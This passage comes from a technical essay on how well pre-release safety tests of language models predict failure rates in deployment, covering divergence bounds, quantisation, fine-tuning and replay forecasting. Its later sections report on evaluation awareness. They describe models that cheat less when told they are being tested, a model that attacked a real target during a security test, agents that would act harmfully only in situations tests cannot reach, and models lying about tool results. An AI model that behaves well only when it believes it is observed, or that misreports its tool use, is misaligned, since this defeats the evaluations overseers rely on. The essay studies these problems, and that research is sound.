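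To guarantee a deployment rate of at most 1 in 1,000 from a test rate of 1 in 10,000, the divergence over the whole reply must be no more than 0.0014 nats, or 0.0000014 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. A model may exceed this limit even if its weights are unchanged. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the software that generates text and the software that trains a model assign different probabilities to the same tokens, because their numerical methods and precision differ. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports cases in which one token had a probability above 0.4 in the generating software and as little as 0.01 in the training software, while the other tokens in the sequence differed by about 0.001 on average. A difference between 0.4 and 0.01 contributes at least 1.2 nats at that position.

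Measuring such small divergences also requires careful arithmetic. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that PyTorch's KL function was least reliable for the quantised models closest to the original. In a comparison of two ways of running the same model, the function was wrong by more than 600% at two of the three precisions tested. Calculating KL from the models' raw outputs kept the error below 0.05%.

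### Estimating KL between two models

The sum over all possible replies is far too long to calculate, so developers estimate it from samples. The simple estimator draws M replies from the deployed model and averages their log ratios:

(1/M) Σ [ln P(y_i) − ln Q(y_i)].

The mean log ratio over M independent samples is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. Its variance is the variance of the log ratio divided by M, but the estimate can be negative when the sample is small.

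Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the variance by using information that the simple estimator throws away. At each position the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, but the simple estimator uses only the probability of the token drawn. Their version calculates the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position of a sampled reply, and adds up the results:

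Σ_t Σ_v P(v|y_<t) ln(P(v|y_<t)/Q(v|y_<t)),

where y_<t is the reply before position t and v runs over all tokens. By the chain rule, this has the same average as the simple estimator. Its variance is never larger, because it removes the randomness in which token came next, and every term is non-negative. Statisticians call this method Rao–Blackwellisation.

To test an improved estimator of KL divergence, Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. The fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the original was 6.76 nats. With one continuation per prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.16 nats for the simple estimator and 0.11 for the improved one, so the improved estimator needed about half as many samples for the same precision.

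They also tested a popular correction that adds Q(y)/P(y) − 1 to each log ratio. The added term averages zero in theory and keeps every estimate non-negative, but in the experiment the corrected estimator gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. Rare samples, often negative reviews, distorted the result because the original model assigned them much higher probability than the fine-tuned one did, which made their Q/P ratios very large. For some prompts, the variance could be unbounded.

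### Why Rényi estimates are less stable

Rényi estimates have the same weakness because they average powers of the density ratio instead of its logarithm. At order 2, the developer has to average P(y)/Q(y) over deployed replies, and this ratio is the product of the ratios for each token in a reply.

Suppose the log ratio of a long reply is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of D nats. Its variance must then be 2D, because Q/P averages 1 under P. The order-2 divergence is also 2D, and the replies that determine it have log ratios near 3D. For D = 1, about 1 reply in 13 has a log ratio that high. For D = 10, which is only 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, about 1 in 260,000 does. A hundred replies would estimate a KL divergence of 10 nats with a standard error of about 0.45, but would almost never include one of the replies that determine the order-2 divergence. The token-by-token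 improvement also doesn't carry over to Rényi divergences, which lack the simple chain rule it relies on.

Real ratios can have heavier tails than a normal approximation implies. Li, Zhou and Lan corrected for an outdated text generator during training by weighting its samples. On one model the correction failed at training step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the actual sample size. A normal approximation had predicted this for step 14.

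### Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers

Some changes to a model limit the density ratio by construction, so the developer doesn't need to estimate it. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n replies to a prompt, a reward model scores them and the user sees the highest-scoring one. A reply can be shown only if it is among the n draws, and the probability that it is among them is at most n times its probability in a single draw. The maximum divergence is therefore at most ln n, and P(A) ≤ nQ(A) when the prompts stay the same.

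For the KL divergence, rank the possible replies by score from 0 to 1. If there are no ties, the rank u of a single draw is uniform, and the best of n has density nu^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this value as an upper bound, along with one for the Rényi divergence at every other order:

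(1/(α − 1)) ln(n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1)).

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the exact KL divergence can level off while the formula keeps rising. For example, with only two equally likely replies, the exact divergence cannot exceed ln 2.

For n = 16 and a test failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the bounds are:

| Order | Divergence, at most (nats) | Limit on deployment failures |
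|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 1.84 | 26% |
| 2 | 2.11 | 2.7% |
| ∞ | 2.77 | 0.16% |

The last limit is almost exact. In the worst case, where the reward model scored every harmful reply above every harmless one, the failure rate would be 1 − 0.9999^16, also about 0.16%. The guarantee therefore holds however flawed the reward model is, and it does not weaken as replies get longer. It weakens over several turns, however, because choosing the best of 16 replies at each of ten turns allows a ratio of up to 16^10 for the whole conversation.

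A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution by expected utility and samples from the top share s in proportion to their base probabilities. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition. Every output in the top share becomes 1/s times as likely and all others become impossible, so P(A) ≤ Q(A)/s for any set of outputs A, where Q is the base distribution and P is the quantilizer's. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% can therefore raise a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to at most 1%. Its maximum divergence and KL divergence are both ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Best-of-100 has the same maximum divergence but a KL divergence of 3.62 nats.

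These limits multiply with limits on the change of prompts. If half of the test prompts are random draws from deployment, the change of prompts can at most double the failure rate. If the deployed system also picks the best of four replies, the deployment failure rate P(A) is at most 2 × 4 = 8 times the test failure rate Q(A).

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has no such cap, since the penalty limits only an average of log ratios. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) also show theoretically that if the reference model only predicts what a trusted agent would do, staying close to it in KL does not reliably control an advanced agent's behaviour. They found some evidence of this failure when fine-tuning a language model, but say that current systems are too weak to show it exactly.

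### Does divergence predict safety after quantisation?

Fine-tuning and quantisation do not inherently limit how far the deployed model can diverge from the tested one, so whether the measured divergence is informative is an empirical question. For quantisation, the best evidence suggests that divergence is a poor guide to safety.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, studied quantised copies of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. As a rough substitute for KL, Kaya measured how much less probability each copy assigned than the original model to the original's replies to 200 harmless prompts. The "forced start" safety test used harmful requests and made each reply begin with eight tokens of a compliant answer from a copy of the same model altered to stop it refusing. The "free start" test used 400 jailbreak prompts and did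 not fix how replies began. The table shows the change in the percentage of replies that a judge model classified as compliant.

| Copy | Likelihood loss (nats per token) | Forced start (points) | Free start (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, default 4-bit | 0.144 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 format | 0.265 | −0.7 | not given |
| Qwen3-4B, default 4-bit | 0.138 | −1.6 | +3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, default 4-bit | 0.038 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
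| Llama-3.2-3B, half the rounding error | 0.005 | not given | −5.8 |

The Llama copy with the smallest loss, 0.005 nats per token, complied with jailbreaks 5.8 points less often, while compliance hardly changed for the Qwen copy with the largest loss. The default 4-bit Llama copy also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak 5.7 points more often, so the fall in compliance was not clearly a gain in safety.

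Kaya then replaced the rounding error with random errors of the same size. Some of these raised compliance and others lowered it, with an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of the rounding error reversed the estimated effect, and scaling the error up made the effect larger. So within one model and one pattern of error, a larger divergence went with a larger change in behaviour. This did not hold across different patterns, because a divergence measures how much the model changed but not whether it became more likely to refuse or to comply.

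These results do not contradict the bounds. Kaya's replies had up to 128 tokens, so a loss of 0.005 nats per token could add up to 0.64 nats. If this were the KL divergence on the jailbreak prompts, Pinsker's inequality would allow a change of up to 57 percentage points. But Kaya measured the loss on harmless prompts and used greedy decoding, and the divergence between sampled replies does not limit how much greedy replies can change.

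In Felicio's larger comparison, nine kinds of alteration changed about the same number of top token choices at the same KL divergence for one model on one set of texts. Across models and texts, the relation varied fourfold, mainly because averaging over tokens hides whether the divergence is spread evenly or concentrated in a few places. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, tracked the share of changed choices much more consistently. But neither measure shows how changed choices affect performance. On one model, two ways of removing weights gave the same KL divergence, 0.10 nats per token, and nearly the same share of changed choices, but one lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

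General measures of quality do no better. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The change in the first token's uncertainty, a quantity related to KL, did not distinguish these dangerous cases from harmless ones. The paper did not measure KL itself.

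### Does it predict safety after fine-tuning?

The case for KL is stronger here. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that how much a fine-tuned model forgets of its earlier abilities is determined by its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an R² of 0.96, meaning that KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. It calls the result surprising because KL was measured on prompts from the new task, not the old ones.

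In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting in Llama and Qwen models on tasks that included two safety data sets. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own current outputs as training data, because removing its KL penalty changed little in most comparisons. Their measure of forgetting averages the safety results with those from the other tasks, so it does not show how safety alone changed.

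A KL divergence averaged over ordinary prompts can also be tiny despite a large change in safety. Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and that fine-tuning raises the probability of a compliant reply to such prompts from 0.1% to 50%, without changing anything else. If the first token determines whether the model complies, the divergence on a harmful prompt is 2.76 nats, all from that token. Averaged over all prompts and 1,000 tokens per reply, it is only 0.0000028 nats per token, yet the overall failure rate has risen 500-fold, from 1 in a million to 1 in 2,000. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) makes the same point about training methods that limit the average loss of safety, since the average over many easy examples can stay low even when a few others get much worse.

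Several experiments suggest that refusals depend on the first few tokens. *SafeCOMM* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on telecommunications data with base models that had no safety training. On harmful prompts, the two differed strongly in the first few tokens and then quickly became similar. *Steering Externalities* (2026) altered models' internal activity for harmless purposes, such as making them answer in JSON. This made jailbreaks more likely to succeed, and the KL divergence from the original model again peaked in the first tokens.

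It therefore makes sense to measure KL on harmful prompts and report it by position. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves that the loss of a safety skill equals the KL divergence on the prompts relevant to that skill, assuming the original model was perfect at it. In *DataShield* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmless examples with a low predicted risk to safety stayed very close to the original on harmful prompts, as this account predicts. But the same divergence can affect models differently. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tracked a safety score as KL rose during harmless fine-tuning, and found that the score held up better in models whose earlier training had prepared them for such changes.

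A large divergence can also accompany a modest change in safety. Latif and colleagues switched on the "thinking" mode of four Qwen3 models, which makes the models write out their reasoning before answering. The weights stayed the same, but outputs with and without reasoning look so different that the divergence between them must be very large. Yet the rate of unsafe final answers rose by only 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points.

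### Testing the deployed version directly

A developer who can run both versions on harmful prompts can also compare their decisions. Felicio recommends counting changed decisions whenever both models are available, because it takes no more work than measuring a divergence. Kaya likewise concludes that developers should test each quantised copy against its original.

Counting changed verdicts also gives an upper bound on the deployed model's failure rate on the test distribution. That rate is at most Q(A) + h, where h is the probability that a test prompt passes with the tested model but fails with the deployed one. If none of 30,000 independent prompts changes from pass to fail, then by the rule of three h is at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) uses essentially this calculation to limit how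 often a quantised model's results differ from a reference model's on new text. It also counts only the cases that get worse, so that improvements elsewhere cannot cancel them out.

This replaces an unknown divergence between models with a simple count, but only for prompts like those in the test. A change that affects 1 prompt in a million would probably not show up in either the count or an estimated KL divergence, but a cap such as the one for best-of-n sampling would still hold.

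## Inputs the tests never reach and tests the model recognises

Testing the exact model that users will get removes one gap between testing and deployment, but users can still send inputs that no test contains. The tests give no evidence about those inputs, and if the tests could never have produced them, the KL divergence and every Rényi divergence of higher order are infinite. A model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use poses a related problem, because it may fail only when it detects no test.

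### A gap in the test's coverage

Suppose a developer tests a chat model only on typed messages, but 1 in 1,000 deployment conversations includes an attached file. Let B be the set of conversations with attached files. Then P(B) is 1/1,000 and Q(B) is zero, so absolute continuity fails and D(P||Q) is infinite at order 1 and above. The bounds at those orders allow a deployment failure rate of 100%, whatever the test results.

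Real evaluations have gaps like this. Williams and colleagues replay past ChatGPT conversations to a new model. They left out conversations with file attachments because their software could not process them, and also left out business traffic and temporary chats. They note that their estimates mainly represent the remaining traffic.

A developer who knows the size of the gap can do better than 100% by treating the two kinds of traffic separately. If the model fails on at most 1 in 10,000 typed conversations, and users' typed conversations match the test, then even a model that fails on every attachment has

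P(A) ≤ 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.0001 = 0.0011,

or 0.11%. Rényi divergences below order 1 can also take the size of the gap into account. At order 1/2 the divergence is only 0.001 nats, which gives a limit of 0.17%. Both calculations need P(B). Logs can supply it for something as visible as an attachment, but not for a kind of request that nobody has thought of.

### A safe and an unsafe model with the same transcripts

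In *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Liu works out the consequences for agents. An agent's next action depends on its history, meaning everything it has received and done so far, and a policy is the rule that links histories to actions. An evaluator observes transcripts of test runs and wants to establish that deployment risk is below some limit.

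Suppose deployment includes a set B of histories that the evaluation cannot reach. For any safe policy, we can construct a second policy that copies it on every history the evaluation can reach but fails on B. The two policies produce test transcripts with the same distribution, so no scoring rule or statistical method can tell them apart, however many tests are run.

The construction works only if the second policy is a real possibility, so Liu requires that the set of policies under consideration allow behaviour to vary outside the tested histories. If a developer could show that no model produced by a given training method behaves well on tested histories and badly on B, the tests would be evidence about B.

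Liu shows that if the evaluator reaches B with only probability ε per episode (one complete run of the agent), reliable detection takes on the order of 1/ε episodes. The two policies differ only in episodes that reach B, and by the rule of three, it takes about 3/ε episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For the earlier slice that made up 1 in 10 million test cases, that is 30 million episodes. Williams and colleagues concede that their own method has the same limit, since a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million; the chance of it appearing is about 10%.

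### Bridge assumptions

Liu accepts that behavioural tests are useful for debugging and for estimating risk on the tested distribution. But the tests can certify a deployment only with what Liu calls a bridge assumption, which links the histories in the evaluation to those in deployment.

One such bridge is "support expansion", which changes the test so that it reaches B. Drawing a known share of test cases from real traffic does this for everything users currently send, but not for requests that do not exist yet, such as those that will use an unreleased tool.

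"Structural restrictions" rule out some unsafe policies in advance. The cap on best-of-n sampling is a mild example, since it limits how far selection can raise the failure rate on any prompt, including untested ones. Payment software that blocks every transfer above $100 is a stronger example, since it prevents larger losses through that channel on every history, whatever the agent's policy.

Liu also lists "trusted non-behavioral evidence", which measurements of a model's internal activity might provide. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that test recognition could reduce the value of black-box evaluations, which observe only a model's inputs and outputs. Internal measurements may reveal a disposition that no test has triggered. But researchers calibrate these measurements on cases they can examine, so trusting them on B again requires an assumption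 about untested cases.

### Rules that must hold for every input

Some safety claims state a rule rather than an average rate, for instance that a model never reveals a stored password. A single exception can matter a great deal, because an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. Wu and colleagues prove that black-box testing generally cannot establish such rules. For average rates, their chi-squared radius determines how many tests one shared sample needs.

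In their setting, an input is a string of n bits, so there are 2ⁿ inputs, and the model fails on an unknown number C of them. The evaluator can choose each query in light of earlier answers and has to estimate C to within M. The theorem says that no evaluator limited to T queries can do this with probability 2/3 for every model if

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2).

In the proof, a coin toss decides whether the model never fails or fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. The T queries hit this block with probability at most T(2M + 1)/2ⁿ, which is at most 1/4. So with probability at least 3/4, the evaluator would see no failures in either case and would have to give the same estimate in both. No number is within M of both 0 and 2M + 1, so the estimate is wrong in at least one case. The overall probability of error is therefore at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is more than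 the permitted 1/3.

With inputs of 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, even 10^20 queries cannot distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails on two billion inputs. Assuming that the model is simple does not help, because a program can confine its failures to a block of consecutive inputs with two comparisons, "at least this number" and "at most that number". The theorem therefore holds even for small Boolean circuits. The evaluator may make more queries than it would take to write out the circuit and still miss the block.

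The theorem applies to claims that a failure never happens. It does not prevent testers from estimating an average failure rate, because two billion inputs are a negligible fraction of 2^100. Wu and colleagues prove the theorem for circuits and expect similar results for neural networks.

They also describe a class of models for which testing works, called parity functions. A parity function checks whether the number of ones in some chosen set of bit positions is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a test on 20 random inputs would miss an incorrect function only about once in a million times. Errors in this class cannot be confined to a few inputs, which is a structural restriction in Liu's sense, but nobody has shown that language models obey a similar restriction.

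### Test recognition as a divergence

In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified complete records of conversations and agent runs as real production traffic or evaluations. The records came from separate runs of the same model. It correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the records in every category of traditional evaluation, including tests of scheming, coding tasks and mathematics questions, and mislabelled only 5.38% of production conversations as evaluations. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Many of the mislabelled production conversations seemed to come from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

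Williams and colleagues do not calculate a divergence, but their figures imply a lower limit on one. The detector's label is a function of the record, so by the data-processing inequality the divergence between labels cannot exceed the divergence between records. With the lowest recognition rate, 98.9%, the KL divergence between labels is

0.0538 × ln(0.0538/0.989) + 0.9462 × ln(0.9462/0.011) = −0.157 + 4.215 = 4.06 nats.

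D(P||Q) is therefore at least about 4.1 nats for any mixture of these evaluations. By the e^KL rule, reweighting the test results to match production would take about 58 (e^4.06) times as much data. The lower limit does not depend very strongly on how rarely the detector mistook a test for real traffic. At a recognition rate of 98%, it would still be 3.5 nats.

The same labels also give lower bounds on the Rényi divergences of higher order. The table shows the best guarantee each order could give for a model that fails 1 test in 10,000, if the true divergence were equal to its lower bound.

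| Order | Divergence, at least (nats) | Best possible limit on deployment failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 4.06 | 52% |
| 2 | 4.40 | 9.0% |
| ∞ | 4.45 | 0.86% |

None of these could support a guarantee of 1 failure in 1,000.

### When a detector fails

The divergence between test and real conversations must be large if a detector can reliably tell them apart, but it may also be large when a detector fails. When Williams and colleagues replayed production conversations to GPT-5.2, the detector's rate of "evaluation" labels stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real traffic, so the KL divergence between the labels is at most about 0.04 nats. This is encouraging, but the divergence between the labels is only a lower limit on the divergence between the conversations themselves.

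They also simulated coding agents working inside OpenAI, using another language model to supply the results of tool calls. A detector based on GPT-5.4 received one real and one simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. With the best simulation, it picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

However, as with the classifiers described earlier, a detector can score near chance despite a rare difference between real and simulated sessions. If 1 real session in 1,000 contained an event that the simulator could never produce, the divergence would be infinite, yet even a perfect detector would be right in only 50.05% of pairs. A detector may also miss cues that a newer model would detect. This experiment used GPT-5.4 as the detector, while the developer was forecasting the behaviour of GPT-5.5.

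A model's written reasoning about being tested is an even less sensitive detector. In the two groups of alignment evaluations, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in production. Even the higher rate implies a divergence of only 0.31 nats. A developer who relied on this reasoning would miss most of the 4.06 nats found with a direct question.

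### Why recognition matters more than a change of topics

A large divergence need not make a test misleading, because the deployment failure rate reaches its upper limits only if failures coincide with the differences between P and Q. With ordinary changes of topic, that would happen only by chance.

Test recognition can produce this coincidence systematically, because the model can then detect and use the feature that separates P from Q. Suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it classifies a case as a test, and fails 1 time in 100 otherwise. If it classifies as accurately as the GPT-5.2 detector, it fails in about 0.011% of test cases and 0.95% of deployment cases. The rate in deployment is 86 times higher, the largest increase that these labels allow. The adversary in the earlier proofs had to move traffic onto the failures, whereas here the traffic stays the same and the model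 fails mainly on inputs that are common in deployment.

Covariate shift can still hold in this example, because if the input x includes the cue, the model fails with the same probability g(x) wherever x occurs. Reweighting would therefore work in principle, but very few test cases would contribute. Of 30,000 test cases, the model would classify only about 330 as real use. If it passed them all, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.9% on its failure rate for cases that look real. The other 29,670 passes would not lower that bound, because the model would have passed those cases anyway.

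### Does recognition change behaviour?

Recognition on its own is harmless if the model acts the same way regardless. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this by changing one clause in a prompt. The clause described the same request as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, or as a standalone request. They used 20 tasks in two wordings each and collected 840 replies per model. By "evaluation-context divergence" they mean a difference between rates of behaviour, not a KL or Rényi divergence. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the rates were:

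| Framing | Refusals | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 59.3% | 3.6% |
| Live user | 55.0% | 7.1% |
| Standalone request | 47.5% | 6.4% |

The evaluation framing halved harmful compliance compared with the live framing. Compliance fell on 6 of the 20 tasks and was unchanged on the other 14, and a single task accounted for 29 of the 48 harmful replies. Three other models, from the Mistral, Phi and Llama families, leaned in the opposite direction, refusing 9 to 20 percentage points less often under the evaluation framing. The version of OLMo-3 without instruction training also leaned that way, which suggests that instruction training reversed the effect.

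A second judge model found a change in the same direction for OLMo-3-Instruct, but most of the contrast between the models disappeared. The first judge mainly assessed whether a reply helped with the harmful task, and the second whether it contained unsafe material. Burnat and Davidson call the work a pilot and do not treat a change in behaviour as evidence of deception. The results show that a correction estimated on one model could have the wrong sign for another.

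A test on a much newer model found a larger effect. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a coding task that tempts models to cheat. Adding an opening line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work covered a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up more widely, a test that is labelled as one could understate this model's cheating about fivefold.

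OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models succeeded less often in evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving it in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A model's behaviour may therefore depend more on what it thinks a test measures than on whether it recognises the test.

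Models can also mistake real situations for tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test. In replications, the model often reasoned without good reason that its targets were simulated. A model that behaves worse when it believes that nothing is real could behave the same way in deployment. The paper therefore recommends counting bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

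Pre-release tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) indicate that several properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). These monitors typically read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, so written signs that a model recognises a test could also become less reliable. Even with a reliable count of how often a model suspects a test, a divergence cannot be estimated without a matching count for deployment. If the model suspected a test just as often in real conversations, its suspicion would not help distinguish P from Q.

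In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, measurements of the model's internal activity linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 (system card, quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). As cheema objects, the card gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much, which a developer would need to know to correct the measured failure rate.

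### Tests of dangerous acts have to be safe

Some alignment researchers argue that a gap between testing and deployment is unavoidable for the most dangerous behaviour. An evaluator who does not yet trust a model must make sure it cannot do serious damage during the test, but a useful deployment gives the model some real power and therefore some ability to cause harm. Testing and deployment therefore differ in whether a harmful act would succeed, and a capable enough model could look for signs of that difference. It could behave well by default and act harmfully only in situations that could not possibly be a test, so it would not have to classify every case correctly. Those situations would form a set B with Q(B) = 0, as in Liu's construction, because safety requirements would keep evaluators from ever including them in tests.

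AISI's experience shows how realism can conflict with safety. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI's testers had given agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. In a few runs, including the Mythos 5 attack, agents used this access against real targets. AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls on internet access. AISI (2026) later stated the principle that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Each new restriction may also help a model recognise that it is in a test.

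One reply is that a model responds only to the information it receives. If a simulated bank transfer returns the same text as a real one, the difference in consequences cannot affect what the model does. Williams and colleagues tried to get close to this in their coding simulation. They decided against letting an unreleased model act on live systems, since it could cause the harms they wanted to predict. Instead, they gave their simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the same moment, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. These additions raised the share of pairs in which the detector mistook the simulated ending for the real one from 11.6% to 49.5%. However, a simulator can produce inconsistencies at many points in a long session with hundreds of tool calls, and a single one may be enough to reveal the simulation.

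Another reply is that present models have limited abilities, so evaluators only need tests that these models cannot recognise. They could build two artificial settings, one presented as a test and the other as deployment, and check whether the model can tell them apart. But both settings have to be safe, so a model could correctly treat both as tests. The result is informative only if real deployment is at least as hard to tell from a test as the artificial deployment was, and checking this directly requires data from the deployment that evaluators are trying to assess. A model might also hide how much it can detect, although this is harder if evaluators can inspect its internal activity.

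The argument is weaker where the possible harm can be small or large. A developer can let an agent make real payments of up to $10, then up to $100, and use the results of each stage to decide whether to continue. The test doesn't have to imitate deployment because the payments are real, and the limit keeps the loss from each payment small. Such a trial would still miss a model that fails only when larger sums are available.

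## Evidence from forecasts checked against real traffic

A developer can check how well test results transfer by forecasting failure rates before a release and comparing the forecasts with the rates in real use. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI for three successive models. Most of their forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rates, and the worst was wrong by a factor of 21. They did not estimate a divergence or test a divergence bound, but their results are relevant to the bounds because they separate the error due to changed prompts from the error due to everything else.

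### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose users are still talking to GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. The method draws user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, cuts each conversation off after the chosen message, and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply. A grading model then checks the reply for each kind of failure, and the share of replies that fail is the forecast. After the release, the same grader scores real GPT-5.4 conversations. Here Q is the distribution of replayed conversations, and P is the distribution of the later real ones.

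Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million real conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of failure, 11 involving disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and 9 involving misbehaviour, such as lying about a tool's results. The replay covers one reply per conversation, and simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

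The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the replay software after the model came out, and registered a second set on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real failure rates until the next day. The team then found two errors in the figures for the simpler methods used as comparisons. Correcting them made its own method look worse in both comparisons.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

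One of the simpler methods used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. These cover only nine of the disallowed-content categories. Over the three releases, the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses were on extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no direction, but the real rate changed by factors of 2.5 to 18. When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

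The other simple method assumes that the new model will fail as often as the old one. The table compares this method with replay for five categories, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
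| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It also predicted a large fall in "calculator hacking", but the real rate tripled. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

Over all 20 categories, replay was no better than assuming unchanged rates. It scored better in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.657 in a test for improvement). Each forecast was scored by the probability it gave to the observed counts, so common failures affected the average most. Replay's loss on fabricated facts was larger than its overall deficit, and its gain on lying about tools was nearly as large as that loss. Replay had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other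 9. It is therefore most useful when a model's behaviour has changed, but the developer does not know beforehand whether it has.

Across all three releases and 20 categories, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a forecast of no change would also produce a high correlation, because some failures are a hundred times more common than others in every model.

Replay can also reveal failures that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of the replayed conversations would have found it before that release. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. If the audit detects any type of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, this result rules out new types more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. The evidence for that assumption comes from one fairly common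 behaviour.

### Changed prompts and unfaithful surroundings

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed since the old model, or because the replay software differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let f be the forecast from the old conversations, m the rate from this second replay, and p the real rate. Then

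f/p = (f/m) × (m/p).

The first factor compares two sets of conversations with the same model and software, so the covariate shift assumption holds and the inequalities for changed inputs apply. The second factor compares replay with real traffic on the same distribution of conversations, so the divergence between prompt distributions is zero. However, m and p can still differ by any amount because the model's failure probability g(x) has changed.

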